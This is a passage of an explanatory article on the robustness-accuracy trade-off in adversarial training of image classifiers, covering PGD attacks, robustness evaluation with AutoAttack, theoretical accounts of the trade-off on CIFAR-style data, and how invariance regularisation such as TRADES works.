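# The robustness-accuracy trade-off in adversarial training and whether invariance regularisation can reduce it

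## Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and adversarial training

Adversarial training is a way of training neural networks, mostly image classifiers, to withstand small malicious changes to their inputs. A program first alters each training photograph, within tight limits, to make the network's error as large as possible, and the network then learns from the altered version. The method has held up better than most other defences, but networks trained this way make more mistakes on unaltered photographs. Researchers call this the robustness-accuracy trade-off. Invariance regularisation is one attempt to reduce it by penalising, during training, any difference between a network's responses to a photograph and to its altered copy.

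### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that a barely perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it. They found the change by maximising the network's prediction error, and the same change could mislead a second network trained on different images. An image altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

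Most experiments on the trade-off use the same few datasets and networks. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size but 100 classes, so each class has far fewer examples. ResNet-18 is a fairly small image network with 18 layers and shortcut connections that add a block's input to its output. WideResNet-34-10 is a larger variant with 34 layers, each about ten times as wide as in the basic design.

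Robustness means little without a precise limit on the attacker, who could otherwise paint over the whole image. The usual limit applies to each number in the image separately. A colour image is a list of numbers, three per pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255 that software shrinks to the range 0 to 1. Write x for this list and δ for the change. The attacker may pick any δ from the set

$$\mathcal{S} = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}$$

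where the maximum norm ‖δ‖∞ is the size of the largest single entry in δ, ignoring its sign. The number ε is the perturbation budget, and on CIFAR images it is usually 8/255. Every value may then move up or down by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the scale: a value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. Nothing restricts how many values change at once.

Such faint changes are dangerous because the attacker can change every value at once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked out the effect on a single linear unit, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who wants to raise the output shifts every value by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. If there are n weights of average size m, the output moves by εmn, so the damage grows with the number of inputs even though ε stays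 the same. A CIFAR image holds 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. At ε = 8/255 the output moves by about 96m, as much as if 96 values with weights of average size had gone from fully dark to fully bright. Shifts of the same size in random directions mostly cancel out, and with weights of equal size they would typically move the output by less than 2m.

Deep networks show the same contrast, although they are not linear. In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. It classified 94.0% of the clean test images correctly, 92.7% with random noise of size 8/255, and 0% with adversarial changes of the same size.

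### Projected gradient descent

To find the worst δ, an attacker looks for the change that maximises the classification loss, the quantity that training normally pushes down and that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. No formula yields the maximum for a deep network, so the attacker has to search. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used for both attack and defence. It runs as follows:

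1. Start at a random point in the permitted box around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, holding the network's weights fixed. The gradient gives, for each value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step, often 2/255, in that direction.
4. Clip any value that has left the box, or the valid colour range, back to the nearest permitted value.
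5. Return to step 2 until the set number of rounds is over.

In symbols, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

where L is the loss, θ the network's weights, y the correct class, α the step size and Π the clipping. Only the sign of the gradient matters, because under the maximum norm each value has its own allowance and the steepest climb spends the full step on all of them. Four steps of 2/255 are enough to get from the centre of the box to its wall; further steps let the search change course as the gradient changes. A single step of size ε from the original image is the older fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues.

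PGD can get stuck on a local maximum. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images. The runs ended at different points but with very similar losses and no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This was roughly right for their own networks but badly wrong for some others.

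### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote its aim as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change to an image x with label y that raises the loss most. In the outer minimum, the trainer chooses weights that minimise the average of these worst-case losses over the data distribution 𝒟. In practice, the program runs PGD on a batch of images against the current weights, then updates the weights on the perturbed images with their correct labels. It then discards those images because the updated network is vulnerable to different perturbations. With ten PGD steps, each update takes about eleven forward and backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training.

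Each weight update treats the perturbation as fixed, even though it depends on the weights, so the update might not reduce the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient of the loss at an exact solution of the inner problem still gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate solutions, so the theorem does not strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless saw the adversarial loss fall consistently during training.

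In their experiments, a wide residual network classified 95.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly after ordinary training, but only 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The results also depended on network size. Some small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class, although ordinary training could turn the same networks into accurate classifiers.

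In this classical form the network never trains on an unaltered image, which suggests an easy remedy. Hybrid adversarial training puts the clean images back and applies a classification loss to each version:

$$L_{\text{hybrid}} = a\,L(\theta, x, y) + (1-a)\,L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on this mixture in 2014, with a = 0.5 and the one-step attack. Zhang and colleagues kept the equal weights but used PGD. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that adversarial training on full datasets lowers accuracy on clean images even when the training batches include some clean images, so a shortage of them is not the whole cause.

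### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after an attack within a stated perturbation budget. Measured robust accuracy depends on the quality of the attack, because an attack can fail even when some perturbation within the budget would cause a misclassification. The measured value is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack can leave it far too high.

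The most common reason for a misleading figure is gradient masking, in which the model's gradients stop pointing towards adversarial examples, so an attack that follows them fails even though those examples still exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on a form of this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, using attacks designed to get round the masking. Adversarial training was among the defences that did not depend on masking.

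Their paper also lists warning signs. If an attack without access to gradients beats one that has them, or a one-step attack beats PGD, the gradient search is probably stuck. An attack with an unlimited budget should always succeed, since it can replace the whole image. These checks have been public for years, but people still skip them. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a defence for which two existing tests would have given strong evidence of masking.

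Rounding alone can cause masking. Multiplying all of a network's final scores by 1,000 doesn't change its decisions, because the highest score stays highest. But the probability of the predicted class gets so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss to zero. PGD then has no gradient to follow. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identified this weakness and another, PGD's fixed step size, and built AutoAttack to address both.

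AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, so its results do not depend on how well someone tunes it for a new defence. Two are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a ratio of score differences that stays the same when the scores are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the image that alters the model's decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

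Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, to 49 published models without random components. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded ten percentage points. One model's robust accuracy was 89.48% under PGD with the cross-entropy loss and 0% under PGD with the other loss. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and a defence that withstands all four attacks may still fail against a different one.

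Zhang and colleagues used hybrid adversarial training, which combines clean and adversarial images, to train a ResNet-18 with one shared set of batch normalisation layers (layers that standardise the network's activations). At 8/255 it reached 88.06% clean accuracy and 49.75% accuracy under ten-step PGD, but only 7.03% under AutoAttack. PGD results alone should therefore carry little weight as evidence that a method has reduced the trade-off.

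### The size of the loss

In *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) trained both usual networks with classical adversarial training, using ten PGD steps, as baselines for their own method. The table compares their results with those of the ordinary ResNet-18 of Zhang and colleagues. All figures are percentages at ε = 8/255. The robust accuracies of the adversarially trained models come from AutoAttack.

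| Dataset | Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 94.0 | 0 | Zhang and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 83.77 | 42.42 | Waseda and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-10 | Adversarial | 86.06 | 46.26 | Waseda and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 55.82 | 19.50 | Waseda and colleagues |
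| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-34-10 | Adversarial | 59.83 | 23.94 | Waseda and colleagues |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raises ResNet-18's robust accuracy by about 42 points and lowers its clean accuracy by about ten points, or roughly 1,000 extra mistakes on the 10,000 test images. The two rows come from different laboratories with different training recipes, so the ten-point drop is approximate.

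A wider survey, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), found a similar loss in clean accuracy. It compared robust models from a public leaderboard with ordinarily trained models of the same or a closely related design. At 8/255, the robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images and 17.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-100. About half of all the pairings in the survey use a related design; with exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14 points. The best robust models do far better than the baselines in the table. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the survey, a much larger network, reaches 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% under AutoAttack, though the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on the same clean images.

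The 42.42% baseline is also fairly low for a small network. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports 46.95% under AutoAttack for ten-step PGD training of a close variant of ResNet-18. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% for a faster training method on ResNet-18. Some of a new method's lead over 42.42% may therefore come from the weak baseline. Robust accuracy alone doesn't show how much, because a method can also increase robustness by lowering clean accuracy further.

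Tsipras and colleagues argue that the conflict between clean and robust accuracy can lie in the data, in which case no training method could remove it entirely. If it lies partly in how networks are trained, some of the lost clean accuracy could be recovered. The question is then whether invariance regularisation, which penalises a network for treating clean and perturbed inputs differently, can recover it. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) lists invariance regularisation among the recent remedies but still calls the trade-off hard to handle.

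## Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues proved mathematically that the conflict between robustness and accuracy can lie in the data. It is less clear that photographs are like the data in their proof. Several later papers attribute the lost accuracy to too few images, too small a network, or the training itself, all of which could in principle be fixed.

### An artificial task where both cannot be high

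The proof concerns an invented task with two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each input is a list of numbers, called features. There are three premises:

1. One strong feature equals the label with probability p, and otherwise equals the opposite label.
2. Another d weak features each follow a normal distribution with variance 1. Its mean is η for class +1 and −η for class −1, and the weak features vary independently of one another.
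3. The attacker may shift every feature by up to ε, and ε is at least 2η.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000, η = 0.03 and ε = 0.06, a classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy is also 95%, because the attacker can lower a value of 1 only to 0.94, which doesn't change its sign.

The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. But for class +1, the average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its sign is wrong only when it falls more than three standard deviations below its mean. A classifier that predicts the label from the sign of this average has a clean accuracy of 99.9%.

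The attacker now shifts every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class. The mean moves from 0.03 to −0.03, and the averaging classifier's accuracy drops to about 0.1%. No single shift is noticeable, because each feature already varies by about 1.

A cleverer classifier might combine the strong feature with the weak ones, but it can't escape the problem. Theorem 2.1 of Tsipras and colleagues covers every possible classifier for this task:

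$$\text{clean accuracy} \ge 1-\delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, the fraction equals 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy at most 76%.

Out of 1,000 clean inputs, the strong feature agrees with the label in about 950 and misleads in about 50. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes at most ten mistakes. Even if all ten fall among the 50 misleading inputs, it gets the other 40 right by following the weak features over the strong one. When an attacker shifts the weak features of the 950 other inputs, each looks just like a misleading input from the opposite class. The classifier again follows the weak features four times in five, which now gives the wrong answer, so it gets at most 190 of the 950 right. The 50 misleading inputs, after the same attack,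 look like ordinary inputs from the wrong class, and the classifier gets all of them wrong. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most 19%.

This limit applies to any classifier, even one trained on infinite data. The strong feature alone gives 95% on both clean and robust accuracy, and 95% is the highest robust accuracy possible on this task. Each point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers the maximum robust accuracy by 19 points.

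Adversarial training finds this solution. For a linear classifier and slightly stronger weak features, Tsipras and colleagues proved that ordinary training ends with more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training ends with p for both. Adversarial training gives up the weak features and so loses the clean accuracy they provided. Similarly, in linear classifiers for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only faintly linked to the label, while adversarial training did not.

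### Stripes within the attacker's reach

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gave a simpler example, with no randomness in the labels. The input is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Stripes of width ε divide the interval, and the label alternates from one stripe to the next. A classifier that matches the labels to the stripes makes no mistakes on clean inputs. But every point lies within ε of a neighbouring stripe, so the attacker can always push the input across a border.

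The paper splits the robust error, the share of inputs on which an attacker can cause a mistake, into two parts. Natural error is the share that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right without an attack but that lies close enough to its decision boundary for an attack to succeed. The same split led to TRADES, a training loss that weighs the two parts against each other. The table compares the perfect clean classifier with one that answers "positive" to everything.

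| Error | Classifier that knows the stripes | Classifier that always answers "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Natural error | 0 | 1/2 |
| Boundary error | 1 | 0 |
| Robust error (the sum) | 1 | 1/2 |

The more robust classifier has learnt nothing. Its prediction is the same for every input, so an attacker can't change that prediction by altering the input.

Both examples work only if a permitted change can turn a typical input of one class into a typical input of the other. For CIFAR-10, this would mean that a change within the usual budget could turn an ordinary picture of a cat into an ordinary picture of a dog.

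### How far apart images of different classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked this on four datasets. For each training and test image, they searched for the closest training image with a different label, using the maximum norm. If two images with different labels are closer than 2ε, some altered image lies within ε of both, and no classifier can label it correctly in both cases.

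| Dataset | Usual ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All the distances exceed 2ε, apart from a few exceptions in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images from different classes differs by 54 levels in at least one value. Both images would have to be changed by 27 levels to become identical, but the attack allows only 8. SVHN has one duplicated image with conflicting labels and one very noisy image, so the figure of 0.094 leaves out three of its 73,257 training examples. Restricted ImageNet has three duplicate pairs and two noisy images.

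Yang and colleagues then proved that a perfect classifier exists whenever the classes are this far apart. If any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, the classifier can assign each input to the class with the nearest member. An unaltered input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. An attacker who moves it by less than r changes each of these distances by less than r, so the input stays within r of its own class and more than r from the others, and its classification doesn't change.

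The rule depends on every image that each class could contain, including those nobody has photographed. The proof defines each class as the full support of its distribution, but the measurements cover only finite samples. Yang and colleagues say that the proof and the measurements together don't guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution. They expect both to be high on the existing test sets because the test images are also far from training images of other classes. But that distance is not enough to classify a test image, which would also have to be closer to a known image of its own class. The measurements do not cover this.

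The maximum norm also easily makes samples look well separated, because one large difference among thousands of values is enough. The artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. With 10,000 weak features of variance 1, even the closest pair among 50,000 inputs would typically differ by more than 4 in some feature, over thirty times the 2ε of 0.12. Yet the theorem shows that no classifier can be both accurate and robust on that task. Yang and colleagues correctly point out that its full distribution is not separated, because normal distributions have no outer limit, but this can't be seen in a finite sample. Their measurements are therefore good evidence against anything like the stripes, where a moderately large sample would contain close neighbours with different labels, but much weaker evidence against a trade-off that comes from thousands of weak features.

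Human vision is a better argument that a classifier can be both robust and fairly accurate, since people hardly notice a change of 8/255. Tsipras and colleagues accept this but point out that networks beat people on some image benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. They add that even where a perfect classifier exists, current networks may still get part of their clean accuracy from such features, and lose it when adversarial training removes them.

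Yang and colleagues compared networks' accuracy on training and test images to find out where adversarial training reduces it. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of the clean training images correctly but only 83.51% of the clean test images, compared with 100% and 93.81% for an ordinary network. Under a ten-step PGD attack, the adversarially trained network classified about 93% of the training images and 43.51% of the test images correctly. So the network could fit the training set both robustly and accurately, and nearly all of the lost accuracy was on new images. This suggests looking at how networks generalise, but it doesn't rule out an inherent limit, since a large enough network could also memorise a sample from the artificial task.

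Dropout switches off random activations during training to discourage memorising. On SVHN, adding it to adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 91.68% to 93.05% and robust accuracy from 54.17% to 57.90%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 83.51% to 85.20%, but robust accuracy fell slightly, from 43.51% to 43.07%. These robust accuracies were measured only with the PGD attack, so they may be too high.

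### Too few images

If the problem is generalisation, the training set may be too small. But adversarial training adds correctly labelled examples, so it's odd that it should reduce accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) showed how such examples can make a model less accurate, even when the model class includes one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

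Their example is a regression with three inputs. The target is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the method has to find the true weights, which are 1, 0 and 2. The only training example has inputs (0, 0, 1) and target 2. This determines the third weight but not the other two, so the method picks the smallest weights that fit, which are 0, 0 and 2. The first weight is off by 1 and the second is correct.

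If we now add an example with inputs (1, 1, 0) and its correct target, 1, the first two weights must add up to 1, and the smallest such pair is ½ and ½. The error in the first weight halves, but the second weight, which was right, is now off by ½. This increases the error on new data if the second input varies much more than the first. For example, if the two inputs are uncorrelated and their average squares are 1 and 10, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 2.75.

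The harm arises because the method is biased towards small weights regardless of the data, while the error on new examples depends on which input features vary most. With enough training examples, the data determine every weight and the harm disappears, so this explanation predicts that the trade-off shrinks as the training set grows.

Experiments disagree on whether more training data narrows the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap on CIFAR-10 narrowed with more labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, and that it fell behind ordinary training only as the training set grew. A theoretical result by Min and colleagues (2020), which Raghunathan and colleagues summarise, might reconcile these findings.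 As data increase, the gap widens and then closes if the attacker is weak, but it never closes if the attacker is strong enough to change the true label. The two experiments may therefore have covered different parts of the same curve, although Min and colleagues tested their result only in simulations.

For linear regression, Raghunathan and colleagues also proved that a method called robust self-training removes the trade-off. It works in three steps:

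1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled data.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled inputs.
3. Train a robust model on both sets, with a loss on the clean inputs and a loss on their perturbed copies.

The resulting model's error on clean inputs is no larger than the ordinary model's, and its robust error equals its clean error. The proof assumes targets without noise, perturbations that never change the true target, and unlimited unlabelled data. The unlabelled data show which inputs vary most, so the robust model can stay close to the ordinary one where deviating would increase clean error, and change elsewhere.

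In the linear case, the robust part of this loss is an invariance penalty, the squared difference between the predictions for an input and for its perturbed copy, so it needs no labels. The theorem covers this penalty only in combination with another part of the loss, which ties the model to the ordinary model's predictions on clean inputs. In experiments on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra unlabelled images, that tie made a large difference. A method that used the extra images only for an invariance penalty reached 83.2% clean accuracy and 56.5% robust accuracy, close to the 84.0% and 55.4% of TRADES without extra images. Robust self-training with TRADES reached 89.7% and 63.1%.

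### Too simple a classifier

Nakkiran (2019) suggested instead that an accurate and robust classifier exists, but the model is too simple to represent it. A straight line may separate two groups of points perfectly and still pass close to many of them. A curve that winds between the groups could stay well away from all of them, but a linear classifier can't represent that curve.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, give Nakkiran's bound for linear classifiers on one particular task:

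$$(\text{robust error}) + (\text{clean error})^{\gamma} \ge 1 \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

As the clean error approaches 0, the robust error must approach 1. The formula resembles the theorem for the artificial task, but a more flexible classifier could do better here.

In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, some small networks gave every image the same class after adversarial training, possibly because they lacked the capacity for a robust boundary. Raghunathan and colleagues object that deep networks are flexible enough to fit even randomly labelled images, so a lack of capacity can't be the only cause of the lost accuracy. Yang and colleagues' training accuracies support this objection, because a network that classifies about 93% of attacked training images correctly has enough capacity for the training set. It might still need more capacity to learn a boundary that also works for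 new images.

### How far robustness moves the boundary

In an October 2026 paper, Morris and colleagues study the case of unlimited capacity, where a two-class classifier can be any region of the input space, with one label inside it and the other outside. They compare the region for the classifier with the lowest clean error, which picks the more probable class at every point, to the region for a classifier with the lowest possible error under attack. Theorem 2.3 limits the distance between the two regions within a bounded part of the space, where distance means the farthest that any point of one region lies from the other region. This distance is at most a constant times √ε if the border of the best clean region may have corners, and at most a constant times ε if the border is smooth in a suitable sense.

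The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the optimal robust region extends a distance D into the area where the other class is more probable. Removing a ball from that part of the region makes the classifier give the more probable answer inside the ball, a gain that grows in proportion to D. But it also creates a new border, and attackers can exploit a thin layer along it. The resulting loss is roughly proportional to ε divided by the ball's radius. If the original border has corners, only a ball of radius about D is sure to fit, so the gain exceeds the loss once D² is larger than some multiple of ε. The new region would then do better under attack than the optimal one, which is impossible, so D is at most of order √ε. If the original border is smooth, a ball of fixed size fits, and the same comparison gives order ε.

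An earlier bound by two of the three authors was of order ε to the power 1/(d + 2), where d is the number of input values. For a CIFAR image, with 3,072 values and ε = 8/255, this is about 0.999, which is too large to be informative when pixel values run from 0 to 1. The square root of ε is about 0.18. In the smooth case, however, the new bound's constant can also grow in proportion to d. Since 3,072 × 8/255 is about 96, the bound is then informative for CIFAR images only if the rest of the constant is very small.

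The theorem limits a distance between regions, not the loss of accuracy on images, which depends on how many images lie between those regions. In the artificial task, moving the averaging classifier's boundary by only 0.06, so that it answers +1 when the average exceeds 0.06 instead of 0, mislabels almost every input from class +1 and lowers clean accuracy from 99.9% to about 50%.

The theorem also requires every point of the input space to have a positive probability density, so that the two classes meet at the border. Yang and colleagues rely on the opposite assumption, that there is empty space between classes. Photographs can't satisfy both assumptions, so the two results can't be combined into a single argument against the trade-off. Morris and colleagues also say that the result of Tsipras and colleagues is about linear classifiers, but Theorem 2.1 of Tsipras and colleagues covers all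 classifiers, so more capacity would not avoid the trade-off it describes.

A version of the theorem for finite data requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with d. For CIFAR images, even the milder requirement is a number of samples with almost 7,000 digits, while the training set has only 50,000 images. Real networks may need far fewer samples, but this theorem gives no reason to expect that.

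### Images that networks learn by heart

The work so far treats all training images alike. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (November 2026), Lee, Lee and colleagues found that some of them do harm. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training, and called the most frequently misclassified images hard.

Networks seem to memorise the hardest training images. A network reached up to 100% accuracy on attacked versions of the 5,000 hardest images when adversarial training included them, but one trained only on the other 45,000 got 0% on them. In contrast, a network still did well on the 5,000 easiest images without having seen them in training. Late in training, when the weight updates become smaller, robust accuracy starts to rise on the hard training images and fall on the test images, which also fits memorisation.

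Hard images are still useful for ordinary training, though. An ordinary network trained on only the 10,000 hardest images reached 77.60% clean accuracy on the test set, close to the 78.46% from the 10,000 easiest. Adversarial training on the easy images gave 61.63% clean and 39.56% robust accuracy, but on the hard images it gave 19.92% and 8.68%. Guessing would give 10%. The hard images evidently contain patterns that help classify clean images but that an attacker can reverse, much like the weak features in the artificial task.

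The next table gives results from Lee and colleagues, who removed images from adversarial training or changed their labels. The network is a WideResNet-28-10, the budget is 8/255, and the attack is adaptive auto attack, a newer method of the same kind as AutoAttack. All figures are percentages.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, all images | 87.19 | 51.80 |
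| Without the 10,000 easiest images | 87.27 | 49.71 |
| Without the 10,000 hardest images | 84.70 | 53.36 |
| All images, equal label smoothing | 86.96 | 51.99 |
| All images, label smoothing by difficulty | 87.13 | 54.03 |

Removing the hardest images raises robust accuracy by 1.6 points but lowers clean accuracy by 2.5. Label smoothing avoids most of that loss. It sets the target probability of the correct class somewhat below 1 and spreads the rest over the other classes, which discourages memorisation. Lee and colleagues smoothed each label in proportion to the image's difficulty, with the correct class's probability ranging from 1 for the easiest image to 0.5 for the hardest. Robust accuracy rose by 2.2 points and clean accuracy barely changed. Smoothing all labels equally, with the same average strength, had almost no effect. A very light version of the difficulty-based method, with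 a probability of 0.9 for the hardest image, raised clean accuracy to 87.73% and robust accuracy to 52.37%.

On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy also rose, from 27.36% to 29.33%, and clean accuracy went from 62.88% to 62.95%. On SVHN, robust accuracy under PGD rose from 52.88% to 76.53%, which looks like gradient masking, as the paper notes. Under the stronger attack, it still rose from 35.20% to 42.01%.

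The theory in the paper is less convincing than the experiments. It extends the artificial task with a memorisation feature, which hard images have and normal ones lack. This feature is strong during training and weak on new images. According to two theorems, training on more hard images lowers robust accuracy on every kind of test input, and it lowers clean accuracy on normal inputs but raises it on hard ones. Much of this follows from how the memorisation feature is defined. The decline on normal inputs also depends on a constant offset in the classifier, which the proof holds fixed instead of letting training adjust it. If the offset were zero, the number of hard images would not affect accuracy on normal inputs. The model also separates hard images sharply from normal ones, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that real data may not divide this way.

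### What a different loss function could recover

A loss function determines which classifier training produces, but the data limit which classifiers are possible. On the artificial task, adversarial training already reaches the best possible robust accuracy, so a new loss could only trade robust accuracy for standard accuracy, at the rate given by the theorem.

On CIFAR-10, the most robust model in Bunzel's survey beats the adversarially trained ResNet-18 of Waseda and colleagues by about 10 points in clean accuracy and 33 points in robust accuracy. Higher accuracy on both measures is therefore possible on this dataset, so the ResNet-18's shortfall has causes other than a limit imposed by the data. Much of the difference may come from network size and training data, which a change of loss function doesn't affect. If a network is too small to represent a decision boundary that is both accurate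 and robust, a penalty can only change the balance between the two.

When there are too few images, a loss can help if it adds information that the labelled examples lack. Robust self-training does this by keeping the robust model's predictions close to an ordinary model's on unlabelled images. An invariance penalty on the labelled images adds less, because it trains the network not to change its prediction under a small perturbation, and adversarial training already does much the same by giving perturbed images their original labels.

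The accuracy most likely to be recoverable is the part lost to the training procedure itself. Lee and colleagues raised robust accuracy by 2.2 points, with almost no loss of clean accuracy, by changing only the labels inside the loss and keeping the same images and network. Standard adversarial training had therefore not reached the best combination of clean and robust accuracy available to that network. However, clean accuracy stayed at about 87%, so their method did not recover the accuracy that adversarial training had lost on ordinary images. An invariance penalty would have to recover that accuracy as well.

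## How invariance regularisation works

In adversarial training, an invariance penalty can reduce the trade-off only where it affects the network differently from the labels. The size of this difference depends partly on which of the network's responses the penalty compares.

### Three levels of invariance

A network turns an image x into a representation z, and then into one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the class with the highest probability is the predicted label. For a perturbed copy x′ = x + δ, invariance can mean three things:

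- The predicted label stays the same.
- All the output probabilities stay the same.
- The representation stays the same.

Suppose a network assigns three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for an image, and 0.45, 0.4 and 0.15 for a perturbed copy. The predicted label is the same, but a slightly larger perturbation might change it. Equal representations guarantee equal probabilities, since the network computes the probabilities from the representation. However, in a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, many different representations produce the same probabilities, because the last layer reduces 512 activations to ten logits.

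Robust accuracy depends only on predicted labels. These jump from one class to another and have no useful gradient, so penalties used in practice compare probabilities, logits or representations.

No such penalty can train a classifier by itself. A network that computes the same representation for every CIFAR-10 image and gives each class a probability of 10% is perfectly invariant at all three levels, so its penalty is zero, but its clean and robust accuracy are both 10%. Every method therefore also needs a classification loss, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the correct class's probability.

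If the weight on the penalty, β, is too large, the constant network can have a lower total loss than a useful one. The constant network has a cross-entropy loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, and zero penalty. If a useful network has an average classification loss of 0.5 and an average penalty of 0.2, its total loss is 0.5 + 0.2β, which is higher than the constant network's once β exceeds about 9.

### Why the penalty needs no labels

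The best-known method of this kind is TRADES, the training loss that came out of the split between natural and boundary error. For an image x with true label y and predicted label c(x), and with x′ standing for any permitted perturbed copy, the split is

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \underbrace{\Pr[c(x)\neq y]}_{\text{natural error}} + \underbrace{\Pr[c(x)=y \text{ and } c(x')\neq c(x) \text{ for some } x']}_{\text{boundary error}}$$

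In the second term the prediction for x is correct, so "different from the true label" means the same as "different from the prediction for x". The true label now appears only in the condition c(x) = y. Without that condition the term can only grow, which gives an upper limit on robust error whose second part needs no labels:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} \le \Pr[c(x)\neq y] + \Pr[c(x')\neq c(x) \text{ for some } x']$$

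If a network misclassifies 15 of 100 images and an attacker can change its prediction for 35 of the other 85, the robust error is 50%. If the attacker can also change the prediction for ten of the 15 misclassified images, the upper limit counts those ten twice and comes to 60%.

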